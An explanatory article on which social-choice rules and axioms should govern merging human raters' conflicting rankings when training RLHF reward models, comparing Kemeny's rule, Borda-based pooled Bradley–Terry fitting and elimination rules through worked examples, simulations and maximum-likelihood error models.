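# Which social-choice axioms should govern merging conflicting human rankings for reward modelling

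## From many raters' rankings to one reward

A reward model is a statistical model that scores a language model's possible answers, giving better answers higher scores. Developers train it on the judgements of human raters, then use its scores to steer the language model. Raters often disagree about the same answers, so their conflicting judgements have to be merged at some point. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, has long worked on this problem, mostly for elections. It offers many rules for merging rankings and describes which guarantees each rule provides. It is less settled which of those guarantees are worth requiring when raters' rankings are merged into a reward.

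### The training pipeline

After its first round of training, a language model continues text plausibly, but a plausible continuation may not be a helpful answer. Nobody has fully specified what makes an answer helpful. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are much better at recognising a helpful answer than at defining one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability by asking raters to compare finished answers.

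The historical case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as raters. For each prompt, meaning a user's request, a rater ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. The developers then split every ranking into pairs. The ranking ABCD, for example, contains six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In general, K outputs give K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36. This part of the training data had about 33,000 prompts.

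Next comes the fit. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers output X to output Y to the difference between their rewards:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the output with the higher reward a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability. Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss by the number of pairs in a ranking. Without that step, a ranking of nine outputs would count six times as much as a ranking of four, so the step is already a small decision about influence, though they present it as engineering.

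In the last step, the language model generates outputs for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards outputs with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. OpenAI judged the method by raters' preferences, and raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

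### Where the merging happens

Fitting the reward model settles disagreements between raters without a separate step, because the formula has one reward per output and no term for who made each comparison.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One output is 356 words long and the other is 53. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60 of 100 raters prefer the short output and 40 the long one. If the developers pool all 100 comparisons, the best fit makes the short output's reward higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, because the formula then gives exactly 60%. Every user then gets a language model that leans towards the short output.

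How far the model favours the short output depends on the last step. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(βr), where r is the output's reward and β sets how hard the developers push towards high reward. With β at 1, the odds of the short output against the long one rise by a factor of 1.5, the same as the ratio of raters. With β at 10, they rise by a factor of about 58, so a modest majority among the raters can lead the model to produce the short output almost every time.

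Pooling also discards information. The same 60–40 split would appear if 60 raters always wanted brevity and 40 always wanted detail, or if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each leaned slightly towards the short output. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute the problem to the reward model not being given the rater's identity, even though it affects the comparison. They show that, under ideal conditions, the fitted model still ranks outputs by the Borda count, a voting rule in which an output earns points for every output ranked below it.

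Some developers merge raters' labels before training. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard practice as taking a majority vote on each pair and training only on the winner, whereas the pooled fit above keeps each rater's label as a separate training item. Majority voting discards the labels of the 40 raters who wanted the long necklace answer, so a 60–40 pair is treated the same as a 100–0 pair. The two methods settle conflicts differently and give different results, and a team could switch from one to the other while cleaning its data.

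InstructGPT's data made conflicts between raters even harder to see, because the team saved money by having only one person rate most comparisons. Raters would often have disagreed if several had judged the same pair, since Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement of about 73% among those who produced the training data. With one rater per pair, conflicts reach the reward model indirectly, through ratings of similar outputs to different prompts. The team wrote that matching the average rater may be the wrong aim, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group whose members ought to count for more.

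### Profiles, margins and cycles

Comparing merging rules requires a cleaner setting, in which several raters each rank all of the same outputs. A profile is the complete list of their rankings. For any two outputs X and Y, the pairwise majority is the preference held by more than half of the raters, and the margin of X over Y is the number of raters who prefer X minus the number who prefer Y. In the necklace example, the short output has a margin of 20.

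Taking the majority's preference on each pair of responses does not always produce a ranking. With as few as three raters, those preferences can form a cycle.

| Rater | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | A | B | A |
| 2 | BCA | B | B | C |
| 3 | CAB | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, 2–1 | B, 2–1 | C, 2–1 |

A majority of raters prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This is a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. Each rater's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the rankings are combined. No ranking of the three outputs can agree with all three majorities, and neither can any set of rewards, because rewards also put the outputs in order. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit to this profile gives A, B and C the same reward, which implies an even split on each pair, although the raters split two to one.

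Here the symmetry at least makes a tie look reasonable. With less symmetry, the choice of rule starts to decide the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 raters: 4 submit ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The majority preferences again form a cycle, with A ahead of B by a margin of 1, B ahead of C by 3, and C ahead of A by 7.

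- Ordering by Borda score gives CBA, with 25 points for C, 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff, which removes the output with the fewest first places and recounts, drops C first and ends with ABC.
- Ranked pairs, a rule that here discards the majority verdict with the smallest margin, gives BCA.

Each of the three rules ranks a different output first. All three rules are respectable and treat every rater alike, and nothing in the raters' rankings shows that any one result is wrong.

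Testing a model's predictions on unseen data, as is standard in machine learning, gives useful evidence of whether rewards carry over to other raters, but does little to help choose between rules for merging rankings. In one experiment, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group of raters 69.6% of the time. But when raters split 60–40 on a pair, the most accurate possible prediction is always the majority's choice, which is right 60% of the time. Judging rules by accuracy therefore favours siding with the majority, whether or not the majority should prevail.

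Social choice theory evaluates rules for merging rankings by axioms, which are conditions a rule must meet on every possible profile of rankings. Unanimity, for example, requires the merged ranking to put X above Y if every rater prefers X to Y. Checking this requires no knowledge of which output is really better. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, give this as the reason for having axioms, since they apply where there is no "ground truth" to compare with. One counterexample proves that a rule fails an axiom, while proving that a rule satisfies it takes an argument that covers all profiles. People who disagree about politics can agree on such proofs because they are mathematical. Whether an axiom is worth insisting on is a judgement, and it may be different for raters than for voters.

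Much of that judgement depends on why the raters disagree. Disagreement is random when all raters would give the same ranking if not for independent errors. A rater near the end of a long session might miss a wrong date in an output and rank it too high; the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists such fatigue among the causes of poor labels. Disagreement is systematic when it would remain even if the raters judged more carefully or more often. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Most of the users are well off and prefer other content, while the poorer ones depend on this information to learn how they could pay for college. When the disagreement comes from errors like the tired rater's, merging estimates the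 ranking that all the raters would give without them, and more raters will usually help. In the Pell Grant case, asking more users from the same population only measures the split more precisely, and the merging rule determines whose wishes the chatbot follows.

### How the question entered AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, began to frame the problem this way in 2023. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied two impossibility theorems to RLHF. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that a short list of modest-looking axioms cannot all hold once there are three or more outputs. Amartya Sen's shows that unanimity can conflict with letting individuals decide their own private affairs. Mishra concluded that no democratic procedure could align one model with everybody, and he recommended that developers publish the voting rule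 they use and build models for narrower groups of users. The first recommendation is good but assumes that developers know their rule. Two months later, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell published their Borda result, which identified the rule for any team that had simply pooled its data.

In the same month, December 2023, a workshop in Berkeley brought together specialists in voting theory and people who work on language models, and the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues drew on its discussions. They describe pooling as a "rather intransparent or flawed" way to aggregate preferences. One of their remedies is to have a small jury, instead of one rater, rank the same outputs for each prompt. A rule that the developers have deliberately chosen then merges the jury's rankings into one before reward training begins. The rest of the pipeline stays the same. This means paying several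 raters for each prompt, an expense that OpenAI had mostly avoided, but it gives the developers a profile and a merging rule that outsiders can name and criticise.

Dai and Fleisig, working at the same time, were more cautious about how much of voting theory would carry over. They set out how an election differs from the training of a reward model:

| | Election | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
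| Options | A fixed, finite list of candidates | An endless space of prompts and outputs, of which raters see samples |
| Input | Fixed voters, who often rank every candidate | Raters who may not represent the public, each comparing a few outputs |
| Result | One winner, or a few | A number for any output, including outputs nobody has rated |
| Test of success | Axioms, or how much benefit voters lose | Accuracy and performance on new prompts and outputs |

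The jury proposal removes some of these differences by having each juror rank every output in a small set, much as in an election. The difference in the third row remains, because the result must also cover outputs that no juror ranked. Dai and Fleisig therefore ask that an axiom for reward modelling apply to scores as well as winners, and that it specify whether it covers only the outputs and raters in the training data or all outputs and raters. They restate unanimity in this form, but set aside some familiar conditions, such as the requirement that an option most voters rank first must win, because they see no clear counterpart for them in reward modelling.

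They also regard strategic voting, where people misreport their preferences to shift the result, as less pressing when there are so many options and the outcome is a set of scores. Conitzer and colleagues take it more seriously. In their example, two raters score an output 6 out of 10, and a third, who thinks it deserves a 3, enters 0 instead, which lowers the average from 5 to 4. This works only if the third rater has a fair idea of what the others will enter. Contractors who each see a small share of the prompts will seldom have that, though an organised group of raters might.

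## Kemeny's rule, three elimination rules and the standard fit

Suppose a jury of raters has ranked the same few outputs for a prompt, as Conitzer and colleagues propose, and the developers must choose a rule for merging the rankings. Kemeny's rule compares all possible rankings and returns the one closest overall to the jurors' rankings. Instant runoff, Coombs' rule and Baldwin's rule build the merged ranking from the bottom up, discarding one output at a time. Developers who choose no rule usually end up with the pooled Bradley–Terry fit, which is closely related to Baldwin's rule.

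### The rules as procedures

Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, uses a distance between rankings. The swap distance between two rankings, also called the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs of outputs that they order differently. ABC and ACB disagree only about B and C, so their distance is 1. ABC and CBA disagree about all three pairs, so theirs is 3. Kemeny's rule returns the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the raters' rankings, in three steps:

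1. For every pair of outputs, count the raters on each side.
2. For every possible ranking, go through its pairs and add up the raters who disagree with it.
3. Return the ranking with the smallest sum.

The other three are sequential elimination rules. In each round, the rule scores the remaining outputs, puts the lowest-scoring one in the last free place of the merged ranking and deletes it from every rater's ranking. The rules differ only in how they score outputs. Instant runoff, also called single transferable vote (STV), drops the output with the fewest first places, Coombs' rule drops the one with the most last places, and Baldwin's rule drops the one with the lowest Borda score.

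The rules also need different data. Kemeny's rule uses only the counts for each pair, and so does Baldwin's, because an output's Borda score is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. Instant runoff and Coombs' rule need the full rankings. For example, if one jury's two raters submit ABC and CBA, and another's submit ACB and BCA, both juries split evenly on every pair. But instant runoff drops B in the first jury and C in the second, because those outputs have no first places. A team that has collected only separate comparisons can therefore run Kemeny's or Baldwin's rule but not the other two. A team that has kept only the majority's label for each pair lacks the counts to run any of the four.

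### Twelve raters and three outputs

Lederer's *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation* gives a small profile on which the rules produce different results. Of 12 raters, 5 submit ACB, 4 submit BCA and 3 submit CBA. Seven raters prefer B to A, seven prefer C to A, and eight prefer C to B.

The Borda scores take a little adding up. A gets 2 points from each of the five ACB raters and nothing from anyone else, which makes 10. B gets 2 points from each of the four BCA raters and 1 from each of the three CBA raters, for a total of 11. C gets 1 point from each of the first nine raters and 2 from each of the last three, or 15. The three elimination rules then run as follows:

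| Rule | First count | Drops | Second count | Drops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff (first places) | A 5, B 4, C 3 | C | A 5, B 7 | A | BAC |
| Coombs (last places) | A 7, B 5, C 0 | A | B 8, C 4 | B | CBA |
| Baldwin (Borda score) | A 10, B 11, C 15 | A | B 4, C 8 | B | CBA |

Instant runoff eliminates C, so in the second count the three CBA raters' votes go to B, raising its total from 4 to 7.

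Applying Kemeny's rule here requires checking six rankings. The middle columns show how many raters disagree with each ranking on each pair.

| Ranking | A and B | A and C | B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| CAB | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| ACB | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| BCA | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| BAC | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| ABC | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 |

Kemeny's rule returns CBA, as do Coombs and Baldwin. Instant runoff returns BAC, which comes fifth of the six possible rankings by Kemeny's measure and puts last the output that the other rules put first. C is a compromise output that few raters like best and none like least. Instant runoff eliminates it before counting any second choices.

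### Why the pooled fit follows Borda scores

The pooled Bradley–Terry fit also gives CBA here, in line with the Borda result of Siththaranjan and colleagues. That result can be proved with only one derivative, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat it as established in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*.

Let n be the number of raters and n(X,Y) the number who prefer X to Y, and suppose that every rater compares every pair. Training looks for the rewards that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of n(X,Y) × ln P(X over Y) over all ordered pairs. Now raise the reward of X slightly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ln P(X over Y) rises at the rate 1 − P(X over Y), and ln P(Y over X) falls at the rate P(X over Y). The pair X and Y therefore changes the total at the rate

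n(X,Y) × (1 − P(X over Y)) − n(Y,X) × P(X over Y) = n(X,Y) − n × P(X over Y)

The right-hand side is simpler because n(X,Y) and n(Y,X) add up to n. At the best fit, a small change in r(X) gains nothing, so these terms must sum to zero over all the other outputs Y:

Σ n(X,Y) = n × Σ P(X over Y)

The left side is the number of comparisons X won, which is its Borda score. The right side is the number it would win on average if the fitted probabilities were true. The best fit makes the two sides equal for every output.

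It remains to show that an output with a higher reward has a higher Borda score. If r(X) is greater than r(Z), the formula gives X a better chance than Z against any third output, and more than an even chance against Z itself. So X has more expected wins than Z and, by the equation above, more actual wins. By the same argument, two outputs with the same reward have the same number of wins.

For the 12 raters, setting A's reward to 0 gives B about 0.11 and C about 0.57. The fit does not reproduce any of the pairwise counts exactly:

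| Preference | Raters who hold it | Raters expected under the fit |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 7 | 6.34 |
| C over A | 7 | 7.66 |
| C over B | 8 | 7.34 |

Each expected count differs from the actual count by about two thirds of a rater, but the differences cancel in every output's total. C, for example, won 7 + 8 = 15 comparisons, and its expected wins are 7.66 + 7.34 = 15. The Borda scores determine the rewards, so two profiles with the same number of raters and the same Borda scores get the same rewards, even if their pairwise majorities differ.

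The most important condition for the equivalence is that all pairs receive equal numbers of comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked all the outputs they saw for a prompt, which meets this condition within each prompt, but data from separate comparisons may not. In the cycle of ABC, BCA and CAB, the balanced fit was a three-way tie. Suppose the data instead contain ten times as many comparisons of A with B, still split two to one for A. A's reward is then about 0.59 above B's, with C halfway between. The raters' opinions haven't changed, but A now comes first because A and B were compared more often, even though two of the three raters prefer C to A.

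The derivation also assumes that training can adjust each output's reward independently. In practice, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of a text into one number. Adjusting one output's reward therefore shifts the rewards of others, and the fit may be unable to match every output's wins. When all raters put the same output first, raising its reward always improves the fit a little, so no finite reward gives the best fit. Developers then have to stop training at some point or penalise large rewards.

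### Baldwin's rule as repeated refitting

Since the output with the lowest fitted reward also has the lowest Borda score, developers can carry out Baldwin's rule through repeated reward training. They fit the rewards, drop the output with the lowest one, refit to the comparisons among the remaining outputs, and repeat until one output remains. This requires no new labels. For a handful of outputs, they can count wins instead of fitting rewards, because both procedures drop the same output each time.

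With the 12 raters, the first fit puts C about 0.45 above B. Removing A leaves only the 8–4 split between C and B, and the gap grows to ln(8/4), or about 0.69. The order stays the same here, but removing an output can reverse it. In the 23-rater example from Conitzer and colleagues, C led B by one Borda point and A came last, so the pooled fit gives CBA. Baldwin's rule drops A and recounts, and B then beats C by 13 raters to 10, which gives BCA. C led in the first fit because it beat A by more than B did, even though A ends up last under both methods. In a pooled fit, the gap between two good outputs therefore depends partly on how each compares with bad ones.

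Baldwin's rule is also closely related to Kemeny's. If we remove the outputs of any merged ranking from the bottom up and record each one's Borda score among the outputs still present, the scores add up to the ranking's total swap distance. This is because each point represents a rater who prefers the removed output to one that the merged ranking places above it. For CBA and the 12 raters, A has 10 points when removed and B has 4, which gives the 14 in the table above. Lederer points out the same kind of link for building the ranking from the top.

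Kemeny's rule minimizes the sum of the scores that options have when they are eliminated. Baldwin's rule eliminates the option with the lowest score in each round, which can produce a larger sum. Suppose 11 raters submit 4 ABC, 5 BCA and 2 CAB, so that the Borda scores are 10 for A, 14 for B and 9 for C. Baldwin's rule drops C first, which adds 9 to the sum, and then B, which adds 5 because five raters prefer B to A. The ranking is ABC, with a sum of 14. Dropping A first adds 10, but dropping C next adds only 2, because just two raters prefer C to B. This gives BCA, the ranking Kemeny's rule returns, with a sum of 12.

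### Computation and ties

Finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on all large cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is already hard with four raters, according to the conference slides for *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2023). The difficulty comes from the number of outputs being ranked. In the written version, Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) add that even checking a proposed Kemeny ranking is hard, so outsiders cannot easily audit the result. They count this against the rule where decisions need public trust.

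The objection has little force for reward modelling, at least if raters rank only a few outputs per prompt. Four outputs have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orderings. Nine outputs, the most that InstructGPT's raters ranked at once, have 362,880. Scoring each of those takes 36 additions, one per pair, or about 13 million in all, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. The link with Borda scores allows a faster method. The penalty for removing an output depends only on which outputs are still present, so a program can find the best ranking of every small set and build up to larger ones. Nine outputs have 512 subsets, and the program has to compare about 2,300 removals. At 20 outputs, trying every ordering is impractical, but this method needs only about 10 million steps. An auditor can rerun the calculation just as easily. Computational hardness would matter again for a single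 merged ranking of thousands of outputs.

One run of an elimination rule is fast at any realistic size, but ties complicate it because the choice of which tied output to remove can change all the later counts. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, use parallel-universes tie-breaking, where the rule returns every ranking that some way of breaking the ties would produce. In their example, two raters submit ABC, one BCA and one CAB. Instant runoff starts with two first places for A and one each for B and C, so B and C tie for elimination.

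- If C goes first, A leads B by three raters to one, and the result is ABC.
- If B goes first, A and C tie at two each, which allows both ACB and CAB.

Coombs' rule and Baldwin's rule meet no ties on this profile and return only ABC.

For all three elimination rules, it is NP-hard in general to list every result that ties allow, or even to decide whether a given output can come first. Boehmer and colleagues give a proof for instant runoff, having found none in earlier publications. They translate a logical formula into a profile in which each variable has two tied outputs, one for "true" and one for "false". Breaking a tie assigns the variable a value, and the first places freed by the elimination go to outputs that represent the conditions the variable satisfies. A chosen output can come first only if some way of breaking the ties satisfies every condition, and deciding whether a formula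 has such an assignment is a standard hard problem.

This is also easy when there are few outputs. Each elimination depends only on which outputs have already gone, not on the order in which they went, so a program needs to record only which sets can be eliminated, and nine outputs have just 512 subsets. With many outputs and few raters, instant runoff stays manageable because outputs with no first places drop out at once, but Baldwin's rule is hard even with eight raters. A developer who needs only one valid ranking can avoid the problem by breaking ties at random, but the random choice then goes into the training data as if it were a human preference.

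### How far the rules land from Kemeny's

Boehmer and colleagues used simulations to test how often such choices matter. They generated profiles of 100 raters and 10 outputs from the Mallows model, which starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it in swap distance. The noise level runs from 0, where every rater submits the central ranking, to 1, where all rankings are equally likely. At 0.5, a rater disagrees with the central ranking on a quarter of the 45 pairs of outputs on average. At each of 11 noise levels, they drew 10,000 profiles and measured the swap distance between each method's ranking and Kemeny's, as a share of all pairs. They broke ties for all methods using a new random order for each profile.

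Baldwin's rule and a plain ordering by Borda score came about equally close to Kemeny's ranking. Their average distance from it rose steadily from 0 without noise to about 0.1 at full noise, which means disagreement on four or five of the 45 pairs. The Borda ordering is also the ordering of the pooled Bradley–Terry fit, so the repeated refitting in Baldwin's rule added little agreement with Kemeny on these profiles.

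Instant runoff did worst at noise levels up to 0.3, where the task looks easiest. Its rankings there were far from Kemeny's, and ties occurred in more than half of its rounds. If all 100 raters submit the same ranking, for example, the top output has 100 first places and the other nine have none. Those nine are therefore tied, and the random order decides where they go. On average, half of the 36 pairs among them end up in the wrong order, a distance of 18/45, or 0.4. With more noise, more outputs collect some first places and the problem shrinks, but even at full noise instant runoff had about two tied rounds per profile, against about 0.6 for Baldwin's rule.

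When every rater submits ABC, instant runoff allows ACB as well as ABC, so a careless tie-break can reverse a preference that all the raters share. This is a serious defect for reward modelling, and it is worse when there are few raters. If five raters rank nine outputs, at most five outputs can receive a first place, so at least four start out tied at zero. Breaking ties by Borda score would fix the unanimous case, but the result is a different rule, and its guarantees would need to be checked again.

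Coombs' rule avoids this problem when raters nearly agree, because it fills the bottom places using the bottom of the raters' rankings. If all 100 raters agree, the worst output has 100 last places, and after its removal the next worst has 100. The simulations include a mirror image of Coombs' rule, which repeatedly takes the output with the most first places and gives it the highest remaining place. At noise level 0.5, its average distance from Kemeny's ranking was 0.004, or about one pair in every five or six profiles. Reversing all the rankings converts one rule into the other without changing any swap distances, and the Mallows model is symmetric under this reversal, so Coombs' rule should come equally close. Boehmer and colleagues also ran Coombs' rule and found the mirrored pattern.

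An average over all pairs doesn't show where in the ranking the differences fall. At a noise level of 0.8, instant runoff and Baldwin's rule matched the top places of Kemeny's ranking more closely than the other methods using the same scores. The language model later learns to produce outputs with high rewards, so this result favours instant runoff if the merged ranking only has to identify the best output. But a reward model also learns from the lower places, where instant runoff's random tie-breaks would add noise.

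In the Mallows profiles, raters disagree only through random scatter around one ranking. Boehmer and colleagues also generated profiles in which raters and outputs are random points in a space and each rater ranks the nearest outputs highest. This is closer to systematic disagreement, because each rater has a fixed position. The methods based on Borda scores again stayed near Kemeny's ranking. When the space was a single line, instant runoff's average distance from Kemeny's ranking was 0.43, or about 19 of the 45 pairs, while a random ranking would average 0.5. Ties explain only part of this distance, since instant runoff had about 1.4 tied rounds per profile, fewer than at full noise in the Mallows model.

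## When disagreement is random error

Boehmer and colleagues compared each rule's result with Kemeny's ranking, which makes sense only if Kemeny's ranking is a good target. An old argument supports this assumption. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, treated voters as people who look for a correct answer and make mistakes. If raters do the same, merging their rankings is an estimation problem, and the natural choice is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the ranking that, if true, would make the raters' actual rankings most probable.

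### Condorcet's model of error

Suppose the outputs have a true ranking that no rater can see directly. Each rater compares every pair of outputs and gets each pair right with probability p > 1/2. Errors are independent across pairs and raters. If a rater's answers form a cycle, the rater starts again, so everyone ends up with a ranking.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains that with only two outputs, the most likely truth is the majority's choice. Suppose that raters are right 60% of the time in the 60–40 split over the necklace answers. If the short output is better, the probability of the data contains 60 factors of 0.6 and 40 of 0.4. If the long one is better, it contains 40 factors of 0.6 and 60 of 0.4. The data are therefore (0.6/0.4)^20, or about 3,300, times as probable if the short output is better.

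With more outputs, consider a possible true ranking r and a rater who disagrees with it on d of the M pairs. The chance of that rater's ranking is proportional to p^(M−d) × (1−p)^d. The constant of proportionality corrects for the restarts, and it is the same for every r, because relabelling the outputs turns one true ranking into another. Multiplying over all raters and taking logarithms gives

log-likelihood of r = constant − D(r) × ln(p/(1−p))

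where D(r) is the total swap distance from r to the raters' rankings. Each disagreement lowers the log-likelihood by the same amount, so the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest total. That is Kemeny's ranking, and nobody needs to know p to find it. Condorcet himself solved only the cases of two and three candidates. The economist Peyton Young supplied the general solution two centuries later, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) recount in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, a paper they first presented in 2005.

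The value of p does determine how much to trust the answer. For the 12 raters whose Kemeny ranking was CBA, CBA had 14 disagreements and the next best ranking had 16. If p is 2/3, each disagreement halves a ranking's likelihood, so CBA is four times as likely as its nearest rival and 64 times as likely as BAC, the instant runoff result. If all six rankings were equally plausible beforehand, CBA is 72% likely to be the true ranking. If p is 0.55, CBA is still the most likely ranking, but its probability is only 33%.

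The Mallows model, which Boehmer and colleagues used for their simulations, is Condorcet's model written for whole rankings. The chance that a rater submits a given ranking is φ^d / Z, where d is its swap distance from the truth, φ is (1−p)/p, and Z makes the chances add up to 1. With p at 2/3 and a true ranking of ABC, it gives:

| Swap distance from ABC | Rankings | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
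| 0 | ABC | 38% |
| 1 | ACB, BAC | 19% |
| 2 | BCA, CAB | 10% |
| 3 | CBA | 5% |

In this model, majority cycles result from random error, and some rankings still fit the data better than others. In the 23-rater example, where three rules put three different outputs first, the total swap distance is 30 for BCA, 33 for CBA and 36 for ABC. If p is 2/3, BCA is eight times as likely as CBA and 64 times as likely as ABC.

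### What the model supports

If the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, that ranking disagrees with the fewest voters on every pair, so under Condorcet's model it is the most likely to be correct. The model therefore supports pairwise majority consistency.

Treating disagreement as random error also supports reinforcement. Because raters err independently, the likelihood for two groups together is the product of their separate likelihoods. A ranking that maximises the likelihood for both groups therefore maximises the product, and any ranking with a lower likelihood in either group gives a smaller product. This holds for any maximum-likelihood rule, as long as the errors are independent and follow the same pattern for everyone.

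Adding raters also makes the majority more accurate. If each rater gets a pair right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 raters is right 68% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. To recover a whole ranking, the majority must be right on every pair. If each rater is right with probability p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a majority of n raters gets a given pair wrong to e^(−2n(p−½)²). Multiplying this by the number of pairs gives a limit on the chance of any error in the ranking. With p at 0.6, 240 raters are enough for at least a 95% chance of recovering the order of four outputs. For nine outputs, which have six times as many pairs, 329 are enough.

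Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) prove in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that this slow growth is typical. For every rule with pairwise majority consistency, the number of raters needed grows with the logarithm of the number of outputs, and no rule can do better. Kemeny's rule, with ties broken at random, never needs more raters than any other rule. Their guarantee for the Borda count is weaker, with the number of raters growing roughly with the square of the number of outputs.

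Ordering outputs by first places needs exponentially many raters, because bad outputs almost never come first. Among nine outputs with p at 2/3, the worst comes first in one ranking out of 511 and the second worst in two. With 100 raters, there is a 55% chance that neither gets any first places. Instant runoff, which starts with the same count, would then have to break a tie between them.

### A different kind of error, a different rule

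The argument for Kemeny's rule assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge. The Bradley–Terry model assumes instead that raters make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is larger. The pooled fit is the maximum-likelihood estimate under that model, and its ranking can differ from Kemeny's. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, 4 of 11 raters submit ABC, 2 BAC, 3 BCA and 2 CAB. Majorities prefer A to B by 6–5, A to C by 6–5 and B to C by 9–2, so Kemeny's rule returns ABC. The Borda scores are 12 for A, 14 for B and 7 for C, so the pooled fit returns BAC. The rankings differ because B's large win over C is evidence in the Bradley–Terry model that B is very good, but in Condorcet's model it is evidence only that B belongs above C.

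Even under Condorcet's model, B can be more likely than A to be the best output here. With p at 0.6 and all six rankings equally plausible beforehand, ABC is the most likely ranking, at 45%. But B has a 50% chance of being the best output and A only 47%, because BAC and BCA together are more likely than ABC and ACB together. A developer who cares mainly about the best output might therefore put B first. Young also considered how to pick the output most likely to be best, but his analysis relies on an example and appears to be flawed, according to *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*.

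Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common voting rules are maximum-likelihood estimates under some model of rater error. They required errors to be independent across raters and to follow the same distribution for everyone. Without independence, any rule would qualify, because a model could give probability zero to every profile on which the rule misses the truth. With independence, a rule must satisfy reinforcement, which means that if two groups separately produce the same ranking, they must also produce it jointly. Ranked pairs, which discarded the weakest majority in the 23-rater cycle, fails this test, so no model of independent errors makes it the maximum-likelihood estimate. They found the same for Copeland, maximin and Bucklin. Every rule that awards fixed points for positions, including the Borda count, passes.

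Instant runoff is a borderline case of a maximum-likelihood rule. *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, 2009) shows that a rule that treats all outputs alike is a maximum-likelihood rule exactly when it works by scoring whole rankings. Each rater's ranking gives points to every possible merged ranking, and the highest total wins. Under Kemeny's rule, the points are the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree. Instant runoff cannot work this way, because its first elimination takes absolute priority over anything in later rounds. A model of error can reproduce its results by making some mistakes vastly rarer than others, but only up to a certain number of raters. The same construction works for Coombs' rule, using last places instead of first places, and for Baldwin's rule, using Borda scores. Real raters seem unlikely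 to make mistakes in such a pattern.

Ties can also make instant runoff violate reinforcement. Suppose instant runoff returns every ranking that tie-breaking could produce. It returns all rankings except CBA for a jury with two raters for ABC and one each for BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. It returns all except BCA for a second jury that differs only in having two raters for ACB instead of ABC. Reinforcement requires it to return only the four shared rankings for the combined jury, but it returns all six. Boehmer and colleagues say instant runoff satisfies reinforcement, which is correct only for profiles without ties.

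Reinforcement is also weaker than its name suggests, because it applies only when two groups produce the same complete ranking. In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm, 3 raters submit CAB, 4 submit ABC and 6 submit BAC, and instant runoff returns ABC. Swapping B and C in every ranking gives a second group, whose result is ACB. Both groups rank A first, but when they are combined A has only 8 first places, against 9 each for B and C, so instant runoff eliminates A first and ranks it last. Kemeny's rule also doesn't guarantee that an output ranked first by both groups stays first when they are combined.

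### Truth under many kinds of error

Real raters are unlikely to follow Condorcet's model exactly, so Caragiannis and colleagues consider every model in which rankings closer to the truth, by swap distance, are more probable. Given enough raters, all rules with pairwise majority consistency recover the true ranking under all of these models, and so do the Borda count and other rules that order outputs by position. The result also holds for two other common measures of distance between rankings. So when disagreement is random and there are enough raters, the choice between Kemeny's rule and the pooled fit matters little.

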